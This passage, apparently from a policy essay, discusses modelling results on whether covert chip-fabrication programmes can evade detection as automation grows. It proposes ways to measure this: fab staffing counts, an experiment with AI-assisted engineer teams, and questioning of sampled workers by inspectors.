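In the fastest case, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the upgrades barely help. If states also start more programmes when they expect to escape detection, the chance in that case rises to 76 per cent, or 59 per cent with the upgrades.

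Allison and Herzog chose these scores to explore the problem, not to make predictions. Their results depend heavily on the assumption that hiding improves continuously while detection improves in occasional jumps. The model does not represent human sources separately. The nearest equivalent is its 10 per cent minimum chance of detection, which remains however good the hiding tools become. Lowering that minimum from 25 to 5 per cent raised the expected number of undetected programmes by about a quarter. In a fab, workers could provide much of the minimum, so automation might reduce it while also making the fab easier to hide.

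### What to measure

The most direct test would be to count staff by job at fabs that use the same process generation and run close to full capacity. Samsung's first fabs with maintenance robots should provide useful figures from 2028, if Samsung publishes them. The figures need to include contractors, because a company can make a fab look automated by moving its repair work to a supplier.

An experiment could show whether software had replaced tacit knowledge, which a headcount would not. Researchers would give two teams of new engineers the same machines and the documents for a known process. Only one team would have AI tools, and neither would have veterans. The researchers would record how long each team took to reach a given yield and which problems it never solved. If the team with AI matched a team led by veterans, a secret fab would no longer need to recruit abroad.

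Inspectors could test whether workers in a smaller crew each know more by questioning random samples of workers at two declared fabs, one automated and one conventional. They would ask what the plant makes, how many wafers it starts and what share of its chips work, then score the answers against that plant's records. In the example above, workers at the automated plant would have to be about 2.5 times as informative on average to make up for their smaller number.
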